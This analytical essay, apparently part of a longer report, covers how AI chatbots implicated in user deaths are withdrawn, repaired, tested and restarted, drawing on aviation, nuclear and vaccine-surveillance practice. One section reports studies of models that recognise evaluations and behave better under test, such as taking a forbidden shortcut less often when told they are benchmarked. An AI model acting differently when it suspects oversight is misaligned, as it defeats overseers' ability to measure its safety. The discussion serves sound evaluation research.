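The removal of GPT-4o is the best available evidence of what happens when a company takes a popular model away. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 launched. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

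Sam Altman called it "a mistake" to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work, as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. On August 12, he promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to Willison (2025). When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI two weeks later, the company had already shown that it could replace GPT-4o for everyone in a day, and that it would reverse the change under pressure from users.

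OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move people to safer models. If that is right, the public explanation left out the reason that mattered most to anyone the model might have harmed.

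Even 0.1% is about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, and The Decoder suggests it could be hundreds of thousands. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed a dependence on it for work or similar tasks, with some expressing both. One user, a creative professional, described losing the model without notice as a huge blow to business.

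Wu's larger collection covers 61,846 posts through March 2026. Among the posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. The second group matters when estimating what users would lose if the system were stopped, because it suggests that even a safer and more capable replacement can lack what some of them valued.

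These figures describe the most committed protesters, not typical users. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts and those in Wu's from 6,270, and people often exaggerate in public. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, did the main sorting of the posts in Wu's study. Neither study measured anyone's health before and after the change. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had an AI companion based on GPT-4o, feared that the retirement could lead to suicides, according to The Decoder. There is no good evidence on whether it did.

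Other withdrawals give some reason for concern. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research finding that users of the companion app Replika mourned and reported worse mental health after the company removed erotic role-play, even though they could still talk to their companions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) warns that safety measures can cause further harm if companies introduce them carelessly, and finds that no major companion platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

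The protests are poor evidence that GPT-4o was safe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Altman acknowledged in October 2025 that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". The users who felt closest to the model may also have been the most exposed to its faults, so both keeping it and retiring it could have harmed them most.

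The way the model was withdrawn seems to have made the protest worse. Many of the posts Lai analyzed objected to the loss of choice as well as the loss of the model. More notice would have helped, but it would also have kept a possibly dangerous model in use longer. A company can reduce this conflict by redirecting the dangerous conversations immediately and then retiring the model over several weeks, with an honest explanation and support for people who are struggling.

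OpenAI did something close to this, although almost five months passed between redirecting conversations and retiring the model. Users complained that the redirection meant they could no longer rely on getting the model they had chosen. That is a much smaller harm than a death, and a company that had found a common and dangerous failure would be right to accept it.

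## Defining and testing a fix when outputs vary

A company that has restricted or stopped a chatbot must decide what would count as fixing it. For a system whose outputs vary, "fixed" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

| Meaning of "fixed" | Evidence it needs | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation no longer fails | Clean replays of a conversation in which the old version did fail | Uber's revised software detected a pedestrian in the data from its 2018 crash | Other wordings may still fail |
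| The whole failure class fails below a stated rate | Many clean conversations from across the class | The FAA's guidelines for risk per flight hour | Someone has to define the class and choose the rate |
| An outside barrier contains the failure | Tests in which engineers cause the failure on purpose | The Boeing 787's battery enclosure | The barrier may miss some failures |
| The company removes the use | Checks that people can no longer reach it | Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | People lose the benefits, and some may get around the limit |

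Replays of the original conversation that produce no harmful answer are the easiest evidence of a fix to get, but also the weakest. Retraining a model on the conversation that preceded a death may teach it to handle that conversation and little else. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the fix may not cover the next user's wording.

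A promise about the whole failure class is much more useful, but its value depends on how the company defines that class. If OpenAI had defined the class in the Raine case as requests for suicide methods, ChatGPT could have passed every test and still helped users hide a suicide attempt, which the family alleges it also did. The company should write the definition before its engineers start on the remedy, and people outside that team should write the test conversations. Otherwise, the company is likely to end up defining the class as whatever the remedy covers.

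### Containing a fault that nobody can explain

The Boeing 787 returned to service in 2013 although nobody had confirmed the root cause of its battery failures. On January 7 that year, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan, and the FAA grounded the model. Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 by then.

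Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells and changed how the battery charged, to make a failure less likely. It also enclosed the battery in a steel box with a tube that vented smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the design in April, about three months after the grounding. The batteries could still fail, but a failure no longer endangered the aircraft. When a cell overheated in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the box.

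For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a steel box around a battery is a filter, a separate program that reads each draft reply and blocks dangerous ones before the user sees them. A company can test the filter without waiting for the model to fail, by feeding it thousands of replies known to be dangerous and counting how many get through. But the filter is a weaker kind of containment, because it can block only what it recognizes as dangerous, whereas the box contains a battery fire regardless of the cause.

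Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall illustrates the weakness of a remedy that depends on the person at risk. NHTSA had found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and in December Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing and the agency's own tests of them had raised concerns. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. A message urging a chatbot user to take a break has the same weakness, because the user can ignore it.

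A company that removes a use doesn't need to estimate a failure rate, but it still has to check that the removal works, for example that its age checks keep minors out.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each reply has a probability *p* of being dangerous. The chance that *n* independent replies are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

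(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a company that replays a conversation 600 times without a failure can be 95% confident that the conversation fails less than once in 200 replays. To show with the same confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in 10 million conversations, the company would need 30 million failure-free conversations representative of real use.

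Engineers can generate and check 600 replies in a day, but a clinician who spent five minutes on each of 30 million conversations would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years of full-time work. An AI grader could read them far faster, but if it wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 1,000, people would still have 30,000 to check. The target of one failure in 10 million is not excessive, because at that rate a chatbot with 1.2 billion conversations a week would still give about 120 dangerous replies a week.

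A company needs far fewer trials if it knows where the failures occur. The imaginary chatbot from the earlier calculations had a billion conversations in 50 weeks, of which 750,000 were with people in crisis and 7,500 resembled the fatal one. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10 million would mean 100 failures. If all 100 occurred in the crisis conversations, the rate there would be 1 in 7,500, and if all occurred in those resembling the fatal one, it would be 1 in 75.

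| Conversations in the test | Clean trials needed | What the company has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all conversations | 30 million | Nothing about where failures occur |
| Crisis conversations only | 22,500 | No failures outside crisis conversations |
| Conversations resembling the fatal one | 225 | No failures outside that class |

The smallest test needs few conversations because the company has ruled out by assumption most of the ways it could be wrong. If the same fault also affects people who show signs of mania, 225 conversations about suicide without a failure will not reveal it.

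The failure rate a company needs to reach also depends on how many people use its product. In the earlier estimate, up to 1 in 27 dangerous replies might lead to a death. To expect no more than 0.1 deaths in 50 weeks even at that figure, the imaginary chatbot would need a failure rate below about 1 in 2,800 among the 7,500 conversations resembling the fatal one. Showing this takes roughly 8,300 trials without a failure. To meet the same limit, a chatbot with 120 times as many users, about the size of ChatGPT, would need a failure rate below 1 in 330,000 and about a million trials without a failure.

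A clean test can also mislead in ways that the formula does not show:

- If the old version failed only once in 1,000 replays, it would pass a 600-replay test 55% of the time with no repair at all. The company therefore has to show that the old version fails the same test.
- If engineers try ten candidate repairs that each still fail once in 200 replays, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes by luck. The version they choose should face a fresh test.
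- Replaying one conversation 600 times gives information about that conversation only. If a tenth of the conversations in the class always fail, there is a 90% chance that the one the engineers chose is not among them, while 600 different conversations would almost certainly include some.

The company can continue the test after one dangerous reply, but it would need more trials, about 950 in total, to support the same limit of 1 in 200.

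### Why very high reliability is out of reach of testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of critical aircraft software often aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Ten thousand computers running side by side would need 34 years.

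Butler and Finelli also considered whether designers could avoid the problem by combining several programs written by separate teams. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence by experiment at the levels of reliability that matter.

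The same objection applies to a model with a filter. If the model gives a dangerous reply in 2% of risky conversations and the filter misses 5% of dangerous replies, multiplying the two rates gives 1 failure in 1,000 risky conversations. But the model and filter may well fail on the same messages, such as indirect ones about suicide, especially if both have learned from similar data. In the worst case, the filter misses every dangerous reply to such messages. A company should test the model and filter together before it quotes the product of their separate failure rates.

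Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. A chatbot that passed 30 million test conversations would have about an even chance of failing in the next 30 million. If each ChatGPT user held one conversation a week, together they would hold 30 million in about four hours.

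Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US driving was causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, but it accumulated them while already carrying passengers, and it changed its software many times along the way.

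Frequent changes matter even more for chatbots, because retraining can alter any reply. A company has some reason to count trials of an earlier version if the change was small, but a cautious evaluator would start again from zero. Although tests cannot show that a product used by a billion people will cause no more deaths, they can easily show that a common failure has become uncommon, which is often the most urgent need after a death.

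### How each change can fail

Adding an instruction to the system prompt is the quickest change, but it leaves the source of the fault in place and may not reach people who use the model through another company's product. In August 2026, Transluce tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through both their consumer apps and their APIs, and found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This gives some reason to doubt that outer layers such as system prompts achieve much. A particular instruction might still work well, but a company should measure its effect.

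Adjusting a filter to catch more dangerous conversations also makes it flag more harmless ones. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the system's response. Showing a phone number does little harm, but ending the conversation may cut off someone who was getting help.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI's system for routing sensitive conversations to other models chooses a model for each message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). This limits the disruption to users but creates two weaknesses. First, the system has to recognize the danger again at every message, and a person who has described a plan may next ask an innocent-looking question that goes back to the original model. Second, the safer model takes over mid-conversation, after the original model's bad replies, so a company should test it on conversations that have already gone wrong.

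Retraining can address the source of a fault, but it may also cause a regression, where behavior that was fine before gets worse. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* compares a new voice model with its predecessor on difficult prompts. The score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but the score for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, meaning that unacceptable replies in that category rose from 12% to 18%. Testing only for self-harm would not have revealed this decline.

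GPT-5 had smaller regressions when OpenAI updated it in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, which could easily be chance. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Most companies would accept these regressions in exchange for safer replies to people in crisis, but they can make that choice knowingly only if they run the whole set of tests after every fix.

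A remedy can also make a model refuse too much. The main measure in the addendum covers only whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a model that refused to discuss suicide at all could get a perfect score. That model would not help a widow who wants to talk about her husband's death or a nurse who has a question about a patient, and it might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Every test of a remedy therefore needs to include conversations in which the right response is to keep helping.

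### OpenAI's tests after the Raine lawsuit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which gave it a specific type of failure to test for. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line early in a conversation but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards.

Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards do not weaken, because each reply is another chance to fail. If every reply had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 500 replies would have a 39% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply. If the safeguards also weaken as the conversation grows, the chance is higher. Testing single replies therefore cannot show that this failure is fixed.

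Two months later, OpenAI published results for the updated GPT-5, which had gone into service on October 3. It measured suicide and self-harm in four ways:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by AI models | 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5 |
| Clinical | Psychiatrists and psychologists judged 630 replies | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
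| Long conversations | Difficult cases based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail | "Over 95% reliability" |
| Live use | Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the standard |

Results for other kinds of distress were also good. On signs of psychosis or mania, the automated score rose from 27% to 92%, and clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Four different methods are unlikely to all show a large improvement if there was none, so GPT-5 almost certainly responded better in October than in August.

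The size of the improvement is less clear. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The 9% of replies that still fell short on suicide is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails people in crisis. It also combines very different failures, since a reply could fall short by being clumsy or by explaining a method. In the addendum, published the same day, failures fell by 47% for conversations about a user's self-harm intent and by 44% for requests for self-harm instructions, compared with 61% in the headline result.

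Part of the improvement may come from how OpenAI built the tests. It collected cases that its existing models handled badly, so the new model had to do better only where they were weakest. Such a set cannot include failures that only the new model makes. Evaluators could reduce this problem by adding conversations written by people who have not seen any of the models' mistakes.

The clinical and live results are percentage reductions in failure rates that OpenAI did not publish. A 65% reduction could take failures from 10 in 100 sensitive conversations to 3.5 in 100, or from 10 in 100,000 to 3.5 in 100,000. Either would be an improvement, but few regulators would accept a product that still failed in 3.5% of sensitive conversations. An outsider would need the underlying rates to judge whether the model met any stated limit.

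Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a bad reply, reaching the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases. If they made their errors independently, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician was right about 85% of the time. Such judgments are reliable enough to detect a 52% improvement, but not to establish a failure rate of 1 in 200. To measure a rate that low, a company would have to count a narrower kind of failure that nearly every expert recognizes, such as giving someone details of a suicide method.

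The figure for long conversations is the most relevant to the Raine case, but it is also the hardest to interpret because OpenAI did not specify whether "95% reliability" refers to whole conversations or single replies. A 5% failure rate across whole conversations would be a good result on deliberately difficult cases. But if each reply independently had a 5% chance of failing, more than nine in ten conversations with 50 replies would contain a failure. None of the four tests measured what happened to people after they read a reply.

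### Newer results

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced another round of changes, including "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. They are meant to catch requests that look harmless without the context of what the user wrote the week before.

Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI again left out the actual rates. But if safe responses became 50% more common, they made up at most 67% of responses before, since a higher share would now exceed 100%. So at least a third of the responses in this test had not counted as safe, about half a year after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The two tests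 probably differed in difficulty, which is a good reason not to treat either percentage as the model's true reliability.

OpenAI also checked for side effects, and users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. The result might have been different in conversations about grief, illness or crime fiction, where excess caution is more likely. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes about a person's state of mind.

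Outside testing suggests that newer models are safer in an obvious crisis. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with a farewell note or with a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. These problems would be difficult to eliminate without also refusing to help novelists who write about suicide.

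Transluce's 50,000 simulated conversations come to only about 650 for each of the 77 model variants. By the rule of three, a variant with no failures in 650 conversations could still fail as often as once in about 220. Real users may also differ from the simulated ones.

Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called the teen version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas during extensive testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This is compatible with Transluce's more reassuring findings, because a product can respond well to an open statement of suicidal intent and still have other faults that matter for teenagers.

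Tests are becoming more varied. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, and presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers a wider range of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists MentalHealthBench alongside tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

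Most of these tests still rely on AI graders, so the graders' accuracy limits what the tests can prove. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that their grader matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. That is accurate enough to rank models that differ widely, but to confirm a rare failure, people still have to read the replies the grader flagged and a sample of those it passed.

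### Models that suspect a test

All of this evidence depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with a real user, which has become a less safe assumption. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

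In the worst case for testing a repair, a model never gives a dangerous reply when it considers that it might be in a test. If it considered this in 96% of 600 replays, only the other 24 would provide evidence about real use. If all the replays were clean, the rule of three would then support an upper limit of 1 in 8 on the rate of dangerous replies, rather than the 1 in 200 that 600 informative replays would support. A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the real loss of evidence is probably much smaller, but nobody could tell how much smaller from the clean result alone.

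*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports an experiment on whether AI agents behave differently when told they are being tested. The agents were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

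*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behavior depended on suspecting it was being tested, although suppressing features can disturb a model in other ways.

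In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own review linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair because a regulator cannot correct a test score without knowing the size of the error.

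*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's belief about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its behavior more than a suspicion that it is being tested.

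That finding is less reassuring for tests of suicidal conversations than for tests of agents. An agent working on a long computing task may guess wrongly what an evaluator is looking for, but when a simulated user announces a plan to die, there is little doubt about the test's purpose. But these experiments all involved agents, so how far the results apply to chatbots is unknown.

A company can make its tests harder for a model to recognize by continuing real conversations from its logs, as Williams and colleagues did. This may fail for a famous case such as Adam Raine's, because the press has widely quoted some of his exchanges with ChatGPT and a model trained on later text might recognize them. Evaluators could use less familiar conversations involving the same kind of failure, compare replies with and without hints of a test, and report how often the model mentioned, unprompted, that it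 might be in a test.

OpenAI has already gone through this sequence with a model that only its staff could use. During limited, monitored use, it noticed unwanted behavior that its tests had not caught. It paused access, built new tests from what it had observed, and strengthened the model and its safeguards. It then restored access but kept monitoring the model, because it does not expect tests ever to match real use perfectly.

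## Restarting service and watching for recurrence

A repaired chatbot can pass every test and still harm someone once the public is using it again. Before restarting it, a company should write down what it expects to happen and what would make it shut the chatbot down again.

### What a restart decision should record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a written procedure for restarting a troubled nuclear plant. The version from NRC (2023) includes a restart checklist, a formal authorization and oversight after the restart. It is meant to identify what the operator must fix first, check that the fixes work, and set criteria for ending the special oversight. Utility Dive reported that one plant on the Missouri River had to pass about 450 checklist items, covering flooding, fire, safety culture and pumps anchored with bolts that were too short.

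The agency did not yet have such criteria when it handled the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, according to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency still inspected the plant, held public meetings and approved the operator's plan. An agency can make a sensible decision without set criteria, but outsiders then have no standard to judge it by.

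A chatbot has no bolts to measure, so its restart record would rely more on failure rates:

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Fault | The affected versions, the failure class, and how often the old version fails when engineers replay the conversation |
| Remedy | What changed, and whether the change also protects people who use the model through other companies' products |
| Evidence | The number of test conversations, who wrote them, the results for the old and new versions, and any behavior that got worse |
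| Remaining risk | The highest failure rate the tests cannot rule out, and the number of harms it would cause at the expected level of use |
| Approval | Who decided, who advised them, and any disagreement |
| Trigger | The events or counts that would stop the system again, and when the extra monitoring ends |

Indonesia's handling of Grok included parts of such a record. Indonesia and Malaysia moved to block the chatbot in January 2026 over sexually explicit deepfakes (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). On February 1, Indonesia announced that it would conditionally restore access after X Corp promised in writing to strengthen safeguards, limit some features and set up a procedure for responding to incidents (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge*). Officials planned to test those promises after access resumed,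 and said they could suspend Grok again if they found "inconsistencies or further violations" (Business Today, 2026).

The ministry named a remedy, an approver and a trigger for reinstating the ban, but the trigger was too vague. Grok's outputs vary, so someone will almost certainly get a prohibited image from it eventually. The condition could be read as requiring a new ban after one such image or as letting officials ignore a thousand. If the ministry had set a maximum failure rate on a fixed test, both sides would have known when the ban would return.

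OpenAI has adopted a more precise trigger for pausing the training of its models. According to Fortune (2026), automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. A rule for harm to users could also set in advance what happens when nobody is sure, with a deadline in days rather than minutes. If investigators could not rule out a recurrence of the fault by then, the company would restore the earlier restriction.

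Approval is harder to make credible. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. All of these people belong to the company, whereas a nuclear operator needs the regulator's permission. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It conceded that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The same requirement would make sense for restarting a product after a death, and it would at least let an outsider check the argument.

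### Returning in stages

A company can bring a chatbot back for some users before others, without certain features, or for a small share of traffic. Each approach limits the damage if the remedy has failed. The drug Tysabri returned only to registered patients, and airlines flew each 737 MAX without passengers before putting it back into service.

The safest first stage of a restart is often the least informative. If a company starts with its own staff or with business customers, it will learn little about how the chatbot responds to suicidal users, because few of these people will confide in it about suicide. Restarting without memory, or with a limit on conversation length, is more useful if memory or long conversations contributed to the fault, but a good result is then weak evidence that the chatbot will be safe once the company restores them.

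A small share of traffic reveals little about rare harms. The imaginary chatbot from the earlier calculations had 15,000 crisis conversations and about three dangerous replies a week, and one death in 50 weeks. If its remedy did nothing at all, a four-week stage would look like this:

| Share of traffic | Crisis conversations | Expected dangerous replies | Chance of at least one | Expected deaths |
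|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 0.12 | 11% | 0.0008 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 1.2 | 70% | 0.008 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% | 0.08 |

At 1% of traffic, reviewers would most likely find no dangerous replies in a month even if the remedy were useless and they caught every such reply. The stage is still worthwhile because it would reveal a common failure, such as a model that refuses to discuss grief, while few people were affected. If it reveals no common failure, the company should widen access, but it should not treat the lack of deaths as evidence that the remedy works.

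A stage of the restart is more informative if the company assigns users to it at random. If half the users get the restored model and half stay on the temporary replacement, the company can compare the two groups over the same weeks. News coverage or a stressful season would affect both groups.

### How long silence has to last

Suppose a chatbot used to be involved in one death a year, and its use stays constant. If the remedy changed nothing, the chance of a period of *t* years without a death would be:

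P(no deaths) = e^(−*t*)

If the system still causes an average of one death a year, the chance of seeing none is 37% over one year, 14% over two and 5% over three. By the rule of three, applied here to time with the usual 95% standard, about three years must pass without a death before there is good evidence of improvement.

Three years without a death would show only that the rate had probably fallen below one a year. Showing that it had at least halved would take six years, and showing a tenfold reduction would take 30. Useful partial remedies would also often fail the test. One that halved the death rate would save a life every two years, but there would still be a 78% chance of at least one death within three years.

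The calculation assumes that the company knows the old rate, which it usually doesn't. If its only evidence is one death in the first year, that death could have been bad luck. Suppose the rate never changed and exactly one death occurs in 1 + *t* years. The chance that it fell in the first year is 1/(1 + *t*), which drops to 5% only when *t* reaches 19, so a company with no other evidence would need 19 years without another death. Greater use shortens the wait, since twice as many conversations provide evidence twice as fast, but late reports lengthen it.

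### Checking the count as it grows

A company would check the data before three years had passed, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If it ran 36 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 84%.

Vaccine researchers use the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011, to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% however often they look at the data. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink uses it to check new vaccines every week.

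Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the method. Researchers first calculate μ, the number of events expected so far if there is no extra risk, and count *c*, the number that have occurred. Whenever *c* is larger than μ, they compute:

score = (μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/μ)

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the best-fitting higher rate explains the count with how well the expected rate does. Before monitoring begins, the researchers choose how long it will last, measured in expected events, and look up the critical value for that length. They declare a signal as soon as the score reaches that value.

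Suppose a restart record accepts a remaining risk of one serious event a year and plans three years of monitoring. The critical value for three expected events is 3.162. If a second event occurs after 0.1 years, the score is (0.1 − 2) + 2 × ln(2/0.1), or about 4.1, and the company stops the system. If it occurs after half a year, the score is about 1.3 and the system keeps running. Solving the equation for each count gives a stopping boundary:

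| Event | Stop if it occurs by | The same, if a signal requires at least three events |
|---|---|---|
| First | Day 6 | No stop |
| Second | Day 60 | No stop |
| Third | Day 163 | Day 207 |
| Fourth | Day 299 | Day 363 |
| Fifth | Day 459 | Day 540 |

The right-hand column uses a lower critical value, 2.565. A test that cannot signal on one or two events can signal sooner on later ones, and Kulldorff and Silva find that a minimum of three to six events is often a reasonable choice. That is sensible for fevers after a vaccine, but a company should investigate the first death without waiting for a third. Replaying the conversation can show after a single death that the old fault has returned, before the boundary signals that the rate is too high.

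The test catches large increases much more reliably than small ones. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that monitoring over five expected events almost always detects a tenfold increase, after an average of 0.26 expected events. That is about three months if one event is expected each year. The same monitoring detects a doubling only 45% of the time. Raising that to 92% requires monitoring over 20 expected events, which would take 20 years at this rate.

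MaxSPRT also needs a reliable expected number of events, which is its greatest weakness for chatbots. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes an early trial in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the reverse of what researchers expected. Recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Publicity from lawsuits could similarly distort counts of deaths linked to chatbots.

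Late reports are a further problem because most sequential tests assume that the data behind an earlier check will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains. A death that becomes known after 15 weeks changes the data behind several checks that the company had already passed. Risk can also differ between groups. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extends the method to allow for characteristics such as age and sex. A chatbot company would need something similar to notice a danger confined to teenagers.

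A signal can prompt further analysis without automatically stopping the product. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, researchers ran monthly tests and did further analyses whenever a result crossed the threshold. A chatbot company could do the same, restricting the riskiest conversations while it investigates.

### Versions that disappear before the evidence arrives

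All of these methods assume that the product stays the same long enough to be watched, but chatbots rarely do. If a company replaces its model every ten weeks and the old fault caused one death a year, an unrepaired version has an 83% chance of being retired without a known death. Three years without a known death would cover about 15 versions, none of which would have run long enough to show whether the fault was fixed.

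A company can pool the results across versions, but it can then draw conclusions only about its overall process. Fifteen versions without a death would suggest that the company has become better at preventing this harm, but the sixteenth could still be unsafe because retraining could bring the fault back. The company can carry some evidence forward by running the same failure-class tests on every new version and adding the results to the restart record.

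Sam Nelson's death shows how replacing a model version affects a company's public explanation of a harm. His family's lawsuit centers on a May 31, 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT allegedly suggested a sedative to ease nausea from another drug. According to Android Authority, ChatGPT warned against adding alcohol but did not mention the risk of death. When the family sued about a year later, OpenAI responded that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", as quoted in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. In a fuller statement published by Gizmodo, OpenAI added that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress and handle harmful requests safely.

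Even if the statement is true, the current version might give the same advice. If OpenAI has kept the old weights, it could replay the conversation on both versions and publish the two failure rates. A retired version can also return, as GPT-4o did in August 2025.

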